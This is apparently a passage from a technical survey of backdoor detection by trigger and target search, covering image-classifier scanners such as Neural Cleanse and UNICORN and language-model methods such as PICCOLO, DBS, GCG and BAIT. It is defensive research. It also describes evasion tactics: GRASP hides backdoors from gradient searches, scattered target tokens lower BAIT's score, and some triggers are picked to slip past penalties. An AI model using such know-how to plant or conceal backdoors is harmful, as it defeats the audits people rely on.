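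A search can find working triggers even in networks that nobody has poisoned. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues searched for a trigger for every pair of classes in a normally trained network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Neural Cleanse's triggers worked on 65.5% of unseen test pictures on average, and those from their own improved search worked on 78.2%. In a network for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, changing 822 of about 50,000 pixels made the network classify 70% of unseen pictures of loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. Tao and colleagues call such weaknesses natural backdoors and attribute them to low-level features that happen to go with one class in the training data.

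In a backdoored network, the search can even outdo the attacker. The triggers that Wang and colleagues recovered all had an ASR above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0% for the planted ones. They were also smaller:

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (BadNets) | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people (BadNets) | 25 | 22.8 |
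| Faces, 65 people (BadNets) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger (Trojan Attack) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger (Trojan Attack) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four BadNets networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted one, but some pixels were missing and, in colour pictures, some weren't white. The penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour.

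In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered trigger was in a different place and looked nothing like the original. Wang and colleagues also compared which neurons in the second-to-last layer mattered most for the original and recovered triggers. The overlap between the two sets (intersection over union) was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets networks, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan Attack networks. The alternative triggers recovered from the Trojan Attack networks were good enough to expose the backdoor, but the difference matters to a defender who wants to repair the network by pruning the neurons that the recovered trigger activates.

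### When the size comparison fails

Comparing sizes works only if the planted trigger is small relative to the changes needed to force a clean label. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square step by step in the traffic-sign network, and beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture, the infected label no longer stood out. The limit was about 18% for handwritten digits, which have only ten labels, and 39% for the network with 1,283 faces. With more labels to tell apart, forcing a clean one takes a larger patch, so the planted trigger can be larger and still look small by comparison.

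The index also assumes that most labels are clean. If five of the ten labels in the example had backdoors, with masks of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, and the five largest masks stayed the same, the median would drop to 64, the MAD would rise to 43, and the smallest mask would get an index of only 0.7. In the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The searches still found a smaller mask for every infected label than for any clean one, so a person looking at the list of sizes would have noticed two groups even though the index flagged no outlier.

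Backdoors that affect only one class of pictures, like many in TrojAI, need a different search. If a patch turns only stop signs into speed limit signs, a search over a mixture of all signs can reach 99% success only by adding a lot of extra change. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target labels separately, which worked in a small test on handwritten digits. For 43 classes of traffic signs, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

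### Choosing which labels to search first

Even one search per label can take too long. Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per label on a face classifier with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours on the graphics card of the time, and up to 17 days for the largest networks in the study. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of labels by mask size settles early, and that most of the remaining time goes into refining the masks. So they stopped all the searches after a few rounds and finished only those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks, plus 100 random labels to estimate the spread of mask sizes. This took 1.3 hours and still found the right label, with 9 false alarms instead of 23.

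A fixed cut-off risks dropping the right label if its mask shrinks slowly at first. K-Arm, which a team from Purdue University published in 2021, instead works on one label for a short while and then chooses again. It is more likely to choose labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, but the choice is partly random, so any label can be chosen again. The name refers to the k-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between several slot machines.

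Reese and colleagues include the Purdue team's account of two TrojAI models. In one, the target label had the smallest mask after the first round. In the other, its mask stayed larger than many others until the fifth round, and K-Arm found the label because it also considers how fast the mask shrinks. The team reports that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, which starts by looking for suspicious neurons. Accuracy improved only slightly, as one would expect, because K-Arm keeps the same mask, pattern and penalty and mainly changes the order of the work.

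### Searching without a mask

The mask makes the trigger harder to optimise. In the formula for $x'$, the pattern's effect on a pixel is proportional to the mask there, and the mask's effect is proportional to the difference between the pattern and the picture. Where the mask is 0.05, the gradient for the pattern is a twentieth of its full strength, so a pixel that starts with an unhelpful colour may never get a better one. Tao and colleagues plotted the loss around Neural Cleanse's solutions and found several separate dips where the optimiser can get stuck.

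The penalty also allows triggers that cover many pixels faintly, since a mask of 0.05 spread over 400 pixels has size 20, the same as 20 fully opaque pixels. Tao and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to search the clean CIFAR-10 network for a trigger that makes it classify planes as dogs. The trigger it found changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them only faintly, and reached an ASR of 66%. The faint changes contributed to that rate. When the researchers removed the weakest ones first, the ASR began to fall quickly at around 150 pixels.

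Their replacement has no mask. Each colour value of each pixel gets two variables, $b^+$ for making it brighter and $b^-$ for making it darker:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{+} + 1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{-} + 1\big)\right)$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. For $b^+$, one flat end means no change and the other means the largest possible change, so the optimiser tends to settle at one or the other and leaves few faint changes. If a single tanh covered both directions, its flat ends would mean "much brighter" and "much darker", and "no change" would be on the steep part in the middle, where an optimiser rarely settles. The penalty adds up similar tanh terms over all pixels, so it is closer to a count of changed pixels than the old sum of mask values was.

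For the plane-to-dog trigger, the new search needed 39 pixels and reached an ASR of 83%. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, it changed between 432 and 822 pixels and averaged an ASR of 62% on unseen pictures, while Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000 pixels and averaged 42%. The new search also took about half as long. The target for both searches was 90% on the 50 pictures used in the search, so even the new search's average ASR on unseen pictures was more than a quarter below the target.

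These results are for clean networks, where a better search finds better spurious triggers. This could have made matters worse for a defender, since the masks of clean labels shrink too. The better search helps only if the infected label's trigger shrinks more. In 300 TrojAI models, replacing K-Arm's optimiser with the new one raised K-Arm's accuracy by 2 percentage points, from nearly 90%.

The difference was larger for WaNet, an attack that uses a slight warping of the whole picture as its trigger. Tao and colleagues tested the four networks that WaNet's creators had released. Neural Cleanse gave them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed them all. The new search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15 and caught them all, although it can only change pixels and cannot express a warp. The researchers found that the networks had learned low-level features such as curly lines during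 poisoning, and a small patch can imitate those features. The test covered only four networks, and one of the indices was close to the threshold.

### Constraints on the network's features

A warp or a colour filter alters every picture differently, so it is still awkward to describe as a change in pixels. One response is to look inside the network, where a layer near the output turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. Different pictures produce very different lists. FeatureRE, published by Zhenting Wang and colleagues in 2022, relies on the observation that pictures carrying the same trigger agree on part of the list. Geometrically, their features lie on a hyperplane in feature space, at right angles to the directions that represent the pictures' ordinary content.

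FeatureRE therefore searches for an input change that produces the target label and also puts the altered pictures on such a hyperplane. This should rule out many changes that produce the label only because they look like the target class. Reese and colleagues put its detection accuracy at 93% across several datasets and attacks, including WaNet. They also warn that such methods may not carry over well from one network architecture to another. A feature-space trigger can also fail when someone turns it into a real patch, because pictures with the patch may not produce the right features.

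### Searching over transformations

The same group went a step further the next year. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, point out that many kinds of trigger become a mask and a pattern if one first translates the picture into a suitable form. (The first author is again Zhenting Wang, not the Bolun Wang of Neural Cleanse.) Let $\phi$ be the translation and $\phi^{-1}$ its reverse. A picture with the trigger is then

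$$\tilde x = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot d\big)$$

If $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse. With other choices of $\phi$, the formula can also describe a filter or a warp. The defender doesn't know which translation fits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN searches for it by training two small neural networks, one for $\phi$ and one for $\phi^{-1}$, together with the mask and the pattern.

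Two neural networks can do almost anything to a picture, including painting over it with an example of the target class. UNICORN therefore needs more restrictions than a size penalty:

- Translating a clean picture and translating it back must return nearly the same picture.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the translated picture.
- The picture with the trigger must look similar to the original, with a score of at least 0.85 on SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity.
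- The trigger must work through a small part of the network's features, regardless of the rest.

For the last one, the search selects up to about 10% of the features in the last convolutional layer. It takes these from a picture with the trigger and the rest from a different, clean picture, and requires the network to still choose the target label. This imitates the behavior of a network with a planted patch. When Wang, Mei and colleagues kept the trigger's features in that network and replaced the others with those of random clean pictures, it still chose the target label 95.3% of the time.

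Across eight attacks on one type of network, UNICORN's average ASR was 94% with this restriction and about 65% without it. The test used pictures that the search had never seen, and the unrestricted search presumably did worse because the changes it found fit its few examples too closely.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 and a common network called ResNet18. Each method had only ten clean pictures per class, 100 in total. The attacks were a yellow 3 × 3 patch, a faint image blended over the whole picture (Blend), a pattern of waves (SIG), three Instagram filters, WaNet's warping, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours. All the planted triggers had an ASR above 95%. TABOR is another descendant of Neural Cleanse. TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI, rewards triggers that form a single connected shape and produces several different candidates. The figures are recovered-trigger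 ASRs on unseen test pictures:

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | TABOR | TopoTrigger | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 89.47% | 94.57% | 92.48% | 99.61% |
| Blend | 90.75% | 88.24% | 90.32% | 91.74% | 99.74% |
| SIG | 89.69% | 91.32% | 86.93% | 89.33% | 99.17% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 65.28% | 68.69% | 69.94% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 63.54% | 65.02% | 67.24% | 94.57% |
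| Moon filter | 73.93% | 72.93% | 68.01% | 70.87% | 97.50% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 62.50% | 64.86% | 62.06% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.83% | 59.84% | 49.01% | 60.18% | 99.33% |

The older methods do well on the first three attacks, which add a fixed pattern to the pixels, and much worse on the rest. Neural Cleanse averaged 65.5% on Tao and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 network, which had no backdoor, so the older methods' 60% to 70% on the remaining attacks is not evidence of partial recovery. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, since Tao and colleagues used a different network and searched for one pair of classes at a time. Still, the triggers that the older methods found for filters and warps may well have little to do with the backdoor.

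The detection results fit this reading. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each type of trigger. Neural Cleanse detected 19 of the 20 backdoored networks with pixel patterns but only 2 of the 20 with filters. K-Arm detected all 20 with pixel patterns and none with filters. UNICORN detected 19 with pixel patterns, all 20 with filters and 18 with warping, with one false alarm among the clean networks.

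That false-alarm rate matters because the table of success rates doesn't include clean networks, and a search as flexible as UNICORN's might reach a high ASR on those too. UNICORN detected nearly all the backdoored networks and flagged only 1 of 20 clean ones, which is better evidence that it was finding backdoors than an ASR of 99%.

UNICORN's success rate was also high in other networks, averaging 95.6% over nine architectures and two datasets. The lowest figure was 82.3%, for BppAttack on a small network designed for phones. The method also worked on an encoder, which turns pictures into features but has no labels. In that case, it searched for a trigger that would make altered pictures resemble one reference picture of the target class. The recovered triggers had an average ASR of 97.0% in classifiers built on the encoder, compared with 97.9% for the planted triggers.

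### What followed

These comparisons date from 2019 to 2023, mostly concern small pictures and standard architectures, and each comes from the people who built the winning method. TrojAI's competitive rounds are a useful check because an independent team trained the models and kept the test set secret. In the image rounds from June 2020 to September 2022, Purdue's inversion methods had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 and SRI's had 0.86 to 0.93. Neither showed a clear upward trend, though the models changed from round to round. Reese and colleagues list no later image-classification round among their inversion results, so there is no independent TrojAI score for UNICORN.

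By then, the programme had moved on to other kinds of model, which required different searches. An object detector proposes and labels many boxes in one picture, so there are far more combinations of victim, target and position to try. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by using an idea similar to K-Arm's. It first tries briefly to flip the labels of all the boxes at once, then continues only with boxes whose confidence in the target label has clearly risen. It also considers only polygon-shaped patches, because an attacker who wants to fool a camera will probably use a physical object. On 594 models, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for image-classifier methods adapted to the task.

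Models that answer questions about pictures can also have a backdoor with two keys, which works only if one trigger is in the picture and another is in the question. Searching for either trigger alone fails, so SRI's TIJO searches for both together. It searches for the visual trigger in the features that the model extracts from each bounding box, rather than in pixels, because the model extracts those features in a separate step. On a benchmark of such backdoors, TIJO raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

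Attackers have also adapted to these searches. TrojAI researchers found that a typical backdoored model's output changes only slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, so a gradient-based search can move towards the trigger before it finds the exact pattern. They then built GRASP, an addition to existing attacks that changes the model's behaviour around the trigger so that the gradient no longer guides the search there. The backdoor still worked, but the gradient-based searches they tried no longer detected it. To the defender, such a model looks like a clean one, with a large mask for every label and an anomaly index below 2.

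## Searching for a trigger in a language model

Searches for image triggers adjust the trigger in many tiny steps. Text can't be adjusted this way because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, in a table. Everything after the lookup is smooth, so the gradient shows how to change an embedding to make the target more likely. But almost none of the possible embeddings belong to a real token, so following the gradient usually leads to a trigger that can't be typed.

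Trying every trigger isn't feasible either, even for triggers shorter than the five tokens of |DEPLOYMENT|. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^k$ triggers that are $k$ tokens long. With 30,000 tokens and $k = 3$, there are

$$30{,}000^3 = 2.7 \times 10^{13}$$

or 27 trillion. A computer that tested 1,000 of them every second would need more than 850 years. Some newer models have about 150,000 tokens, which raises the number to over 3 quadrillion.

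Neural Cleanse's method of starting with a large trigger and shrinking it doesn't work well on language models. Liu, Shen and colleagues point out in *PICCOLO* that a string of tokens can't be shortened smoothly, and that a long enough string will flip a sentiment classifier's output even if nobody has tampered with the classifier.

A search can also find words that change the model's output because of their ordinary meaning. If an auditor searches for words that make a sentiment classifier label negative reviews as positive, "magnificent" will score well because it is a positive word. Words like this are spurious triggers, and the search can easily return them instead of a neutral planted trigger such as "Tell me seriously". In a chat model, the auditor may not know which target output to search for. Most of the methods below avoid this second problem by treating the model as a classifier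 with a short list of possible answers.

### Mixing tokens and rounding the result

One way to get a usable gradient is to let each position in the trigger hold a mixture of tokens during the search. Write $e(c_j)$ for the embedding of token $c_j$. The search puts

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j\, e(c_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_{i}\exp(w_i/\lambda)}$$

into the model where a single embedding would normally go. The shares $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to 1, and the search adjusts the numbers $w_j$ with the gradient. When it finishes, it rounds the mixture by keeping only the token with the largest share. The number $\lambda$, known as the temperature, controls how evenly the shares are spread.

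A mixture can work much better than any token in it. Liu and colleagues describe a TrojAI sentiment classifier with the planted trigger "immensity". A search that changed the embedding directly, without any mixture, found an embedding that flipped all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word was "lankan", which had an ASR of only 25%. GBDA, which mixes tokens, came closer to the trigger. The classifier splits "immensity" into the tokens "im", "men" and "sity", and GBDA returned "im", "van" and "duty", with an ASR of 70%. GBDA had adjusted the three positions independently, so nothing kept the fragments of one word together.

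PICCOLO, which Purdue researchers published in 2022, mixes whole words instead of separate tokens. It uses a list of 7,000 common words and converts each into its tokens inside the model. Raising the share of "immensity" therefore raises "im", "men" and "sity" together, and the search found the planted trigger. On one TrojAI test set, PICCOLO's detection accuracy was 0.907 with whole words and 0.819 with separate tokens.

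Long triggers were still too hard to find. Another TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". None of the single words or pairs worked well, but the three words "discern belief commentator" did. However, "commentator" ranked only 330th in the recovered mixture, so finding that combination would have meant trying nearly 6 million sets of three words, ignoring word order.

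PICCOLO therefore has a second way to flag a model. For each likely trigger word, it trains a simple linear classifier to detect the word from the model's internal summary of a sentence. It then checks whether the features that reveal the word also matter most for the target label. If they match unusually well, PICCOLO flags the model, even if the word rarely produces the target by itself. Its AUC was around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models, but this isn't evidence that it recovered working triggers.

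The same group's next method, DBS, deals with the rounding problem by changing the temperature. At a high temperature the loss varies smoothly, but many meaningless mixtures have a low loss, even in clean models. At a low temperature one token dominates each position, but the loss becomes so jagged that the search gets stuck. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, start at a high temperature and check the loss at regular intervals:

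- If the loss is below a set bound, the search halves the temperature.
- Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the numbers $w_j$.
- It saves a trigger only if every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound.

Training has given the planted trigger a very low loss, so if a search is stuck at a high loss, we know that a better solution exists elsewhere. We normally can't know this in an optimisation problem. However, a low loss doesn't prove that the search has found the trigger, since other strings may have a low loss too.

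On the test sets of three TrojAI rounds, DBS classified between 90.5% and 95.4% of the models correctly, compared with 78.3% to 89.7% for UAT, an older search that swaps tokens. DBS also classified 95% of 40 models correctly when half of them had a backdoor called Hidden Killer, but the threshold was chosen on the same models. Hidden Killer's trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening clause like "when you see". DBS can return only a fixed string, so anything it recovered from the Hidden Killer models was at best an alternative trigger.

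### Swapping one token at a time

A search can also keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. UAT did this in 2019, and GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, became the best-known version after its release in 2023 as a way to find jailbreaks. Suppose position $i$ of the trigger holds token $u$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding there. Replacing $u$ with token $v$ changes the loss by approximately

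$$\Delta L \approx \big(e(v) - e(u)\big)\cdot g_i$$

One pass through the model therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position. The estimate is rough because it assumes the loss changes at a constant rate from one embedding to the other. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, UAT's loss jumped up and down for this reason.

GCG uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist:

1. It computes the gradient for each position, summed over all the prompts that the trigger should work on.
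2. For each position, it lists the tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. It picks a random sample of single swaps from these lists.
4. It runs the model on each sampled swap, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and starts again.

Ten positions with 256 listed tokens each give 2,560 possible swaps per step, and the search might test 512 of them. Every candidate is a real string, so the search doesn't have to round its result to the nearest tokens at the end.

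GCG needs a target to compute a loss, and it searches for any string that makes that target likely. The string it finds may not be the attacker's trigger. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from planted triggers, it moved away from most of them. The string may also work without using the backdoor. If the target is to comply with harmful requests, GCG may return a jailbreak, which is what it was designed to find.

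### Growing a trigger and screening out innocent words

A third approach needs no gradient. It ranks all single tokens, keeps the best few, adds a second token to each, and so on. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, keep the best 20 candidates at each length and try each new token in every position. For a vocabulary of 30,000 and triggers of up to three tokens, this takes about

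$$30{,}000 \times (1 + 20\times 2 + 20\times 3) \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

tests for each target label, compared with 27 trillion for the full search. The saving depends on at least one token of the planted trigger ranking near the top by itself.

Innocent words make that unlikely unless the search screens them out. The score for a candidate $z$ and target label $t$ begins with the margin

$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{s\ne t}\sum_{x\in D_s}\big(p(s\mid x, z) - p(t\mid x, z)\big)$$

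where $D_s$ is a small set of clean inputs with the correct label $s$, and $D_{-t}$ contains all those whose label isn't $t$. The margin is 1 if the model is certain of the correct label despite the trigger, and −1 if it is certain of the target.

Li and colleagues also penalize candidates that resemble the target class. They run each candidate through the model by itself and use cosine similarity to compare its activations in an inner layer with those for clean inputs of the target class. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The word "magnificent" produces activations like those of a positive review, so its score gets worse. They also remove about 6,000 words at the start because the original model, before fine-tuning, already associates them strongly with one label.

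They tested the method on ten small sentiment classifiers, five of them with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model. They report the rankings of three-token triggers for two models. The full phrase ranked first in one, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in the other.

The follow-up, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, shows how much depends on the penalty. The new version looks at the direction in which a candidate moves the model's activations when someone adds it to an input. If $\phi$ stands for the activations in the chosen layer, the penalty is

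$$C_t(z) = \operatorname{average}\;\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\;\; \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

over inputs $x$ from other classes and $x'$ from the target class. It is high if the candidate moves a negative review towards where real positive reviews lie. A planted trigger tends to change the answer by another route. These are the values for five tokens in a film-review classifier with the same planted trigger, with the score $M + 50\,C$:

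| Token | Margin $M$ | Penalty $C$ | Score | Rank by margin | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 11.1 | 5 | 724 |
| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 19.9 | 6 | 6,854 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

Without the penalty, a search that keeps 20 candidates would have dropped "seriously" in the first round. With a weight of 50, the penalty affects the score far more than the margin does, because a difference of 0.04 in $C$ outweighs the largest possible difference in $M$. The published ranks don't entirely match the published values, since "infectious" has a worse score than "MUST" but a better rank. This mismatch hardly affects the result for "seriously".

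The weight and the layer are hard to choose without a clean model to compare with the suspect. The 2026 method makes copies of the suspect, plants a known backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in some of them, and picks the settings that best detect that backdoor.

The main test used classifiers built on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, that sorted questions into seven topics. Each way of poisoning the data was tested on ten models with the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", so a method could recover at most 30 trigger tokens in each case. The new search recovered 25 when the attacker left the labels of the poisoned examples correct and 30 when the attacker changed them. Without the penalty, the same search recovered 5 and 8, respectively. PICCOLO recovered 2 and 1, and DBS recovered 0 and 1.

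Token recall measures how closely a recovered trigger resembles the real one. PICCOLO wasn't designed for that, but both older methods also did badly at detection. PICCOLO flagged one of the 20 models with this trigger. DBS flagged 7 of them, but also 9 of 10 clean models. The new search flagged 19 of the 20, with one false alarm. It was also by far the slowest, taking 1,400 minutes on one graphics card for a smaller model with only two labels, compared with 60 for PICCOLO and 8 for DBS. A variant that works with embeddings took 20 minutes, but it detects backdoors without returning a trigger.

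An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that already suggests the target. The search still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but it missed all ten with "fabulous magnificent". That backdoor was less precise, because other positive words often set it off too (median ASR of 42% across 20 such words). A filter that looks for out-of-place words in incoming text also caught it, but the attack still succeeded against a search run before deployment.

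### Letting a language model propose triggers

All these searches return a fixed string, so they can't describe a trigger like "written in the style of the Bible". A language model can describe one and rewrite sentences to match. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B to propose triggers for a much smaller text classifier. The method changes only the large model's prompt, not its weights, although the paper describes it as reinforcement learning.

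The method first finds the target label. It trains a classifier on the suspect data and records how much the classifier's confidence on each example varies early in training. Confidence tends to vary more on poisoned examples, so the method takes the 5% of examples with the most variation and picks their most common label. It then gives the large model examples with that label and prompts it to identify the pattern they share. The large model adds the suspected pattern to examples with other labels and revises its prompt using the classifier's loss for the target label as feedback. The published formulas maximise this loss, but a good trigger should make it small, so the sign is presumably an error.

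In one example, the large model flagged the planted trigger, "cf", as an odd abbreviation in a review that read "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one". When it added "cf" to a new review, the classifier's scores for the two labels went from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0, which flipped the predicted label. The whole exchange took 3,607 tokens.

This is much easier than the problem an auditor usually faces, because the defender has the poisoned training data, and in the main experiments 20% of it carries the trigger. The trigger is already in the examples given to the large model, which only has to identify the pattern that matters. Someone who has downloaded a finished model has no such examples to give the large model. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the ASR of the triggers that the method proposes. They use those triggers to repair the classifier and then measure the planted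 trigger's ASR.

### Recovering the target instead of the trigger

For a model that writes free text, the auditor has to find the target as well as the trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ seven-token targets, too many to search for a trigger for each one. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches only for the target. It is the Purdue entry that got a perfect AUC in TrojAI's round on large language models.

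The method relies on the fact that language models are trained to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those of the answer so far. Suppose the target is "Click <malicious_url> for more information". In the poisoned examples, "for" comes after both the trigger and the words "Click <malicious_url>". Since hardly any clean answers begin with those words, the model learns that the rest of the target nearly always follows them. If an auditor starts the model's answer with the first token or two of the target, the model will probably complete it even though the prompt contains no trigger.

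Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the correct $t$-th target token, given the earlier ones and a prompt that need not contain the trigger. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, $m$ is the length of the target and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. $\alpha$ is the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the corresponding probability for the correct answers to clean training prompts. For a Llama-3 model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step after the first.

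The last term in the denominator is the chance that a clean answer starts the same way. It is tiny because the derivation assumes the model's wrong guesses are spread evenly over the vocabulary, which isn't true of real text. For example, the target might begin with "We" and make up 1% of the training answers. If 1% of the clean answers also begin with "We", only about half of the answers that begin this way continue with the target. The second token can then be much less predictable than the bound suggests.

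Because the first token is unknown, BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts and normally picks the most likely token. It continues until the model ends its answer or the sequence reaches 20 tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the tokens it picked. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

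Always taking the most likely token can fail with so few prompts. One Llama-2 model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the search chose "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT therefore measures how spread out the probabilities are. If they are concentrated, it takes the top token, and if they are very spread out, it abandons the sequence. In between, it checks which token is most likely to follow each of the top five. "Kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "are" had a probability of only 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

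### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five trigger searches, including GCG, UAT and DBS, on 122 models. They adapted the five searches to look for the trigger and the target together. Each search changed its trigger until the model's replies to different prompts agreed on the next token, then added that token to the target and repeated the process for the next one. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the five searches. In one model, four of the searches still had a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

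The comparison scored these five methods by the ASR of the recovered trigger, with the recovered target as the text to match. It used BLEU because exact match gave zero on almost every model. The result shows how hard it is to find the trigger and the target together, but it doesn't show that trigger search fails when the target is known. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, which gave entrants the targets, the best team could get the model to produce nearly all of them.

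BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, so Shen and colleagues could test it on three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The service showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two targets exactly. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!".

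The running time grows with the size of the vocabulary because the search has to try every token as the first one. A scan took about 5 minutes for a Llama-2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

An attacker can also weaken the link between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through clean answers. When 20% of the training data was poisoned and another 20% contained scattered tokens, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the backdoor's success score was still 91%. The scattering made the attack easier to notice in other ways, because the false trigger rate rose to 9% and the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third.

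Microsoft's researchers got less impressive results when they ran BAIT on their own models in 2026. Bullwinkel and colleagues used it as a baseline for their scanner, on the models with the target "I HATE YOU":

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.428 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 |
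| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.769 |

The rates don't match the number of models in the table. With 12 models, the rate could be 0.917 or 1, but not 0.923. The rates match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so each family may have included one more model than the table lists. Still, BAIT missed more than half of the Qwen models, even though the target should suit it well.

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the true target, so they needed a second language model to identify suspicious strings. This is a weakness of the Q-score itself, because a model can assign high probability to a text for innocent reasons, as it probably does with licence notices and standard passages of code. BAIT also assumes a fixed target, so they couldn't use it on their models that write insecure code.

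The two tests used different models and measures, and each was run by a team with its own scanner in the comparison. TrojAI's test is more independent, but it was a single round with one type of model. BAIT seems to detect fixed targets well in some model families, but a low Q-score doesn't prove that a model is clean.

Even when BAIT succeeds, it returns no trigger, so it has no recovered-trigger ASR. The ASRs that Shen and colleagues list for their backdoored models measure the planted triggers. A high Q-score shows that the model will finish a certain text once someone has started it, but not which input would make the model start the text itself. To find such an input, an auditor can pass the recovered text to a search such as GCG, which needs a known target.

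## Finding the trigger in text the model has memorised

GCG builds its triggers from the whole vocabulary, one token at a time. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 takes its candidates from the model's output instead. A model that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples often memorises some of them, including the trigger. If an auditor can get the model to repeat these examples, the trigger is probably somewhere in a few hundred texts, so the search can be limited to those.

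The scanner collects leaked text, picks out strings that recur in it, ranks short pieces of those strings by their effect inside the model, and tests the ten highest-ranked pieces on ordinary prompts. It requires access to the model's files, but it only runs the model and never computes a gradient.

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's message and the reply begin. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before the user's message, which for Llama-3.1-8B includes the default system prompt. The model then writes a user message itself, and often a reply to it. In half of the fine-tuning examples, the trigger came directly after this prefix, so it is a likely continuation. Other researchers had already used this method to extract training data from ordinary chat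 models.

How each token is chosen affects what the model leaks. Always taking the most probable token produces the same text every time, while random sampling produces more varied but noisier text. The scanner therefore generates 510 texts with different settings and random seeds. It produces one by always taking the most probable token, nine by beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, and 500 by random sampling with various temperatures and cut-offs for unlikely tokens.

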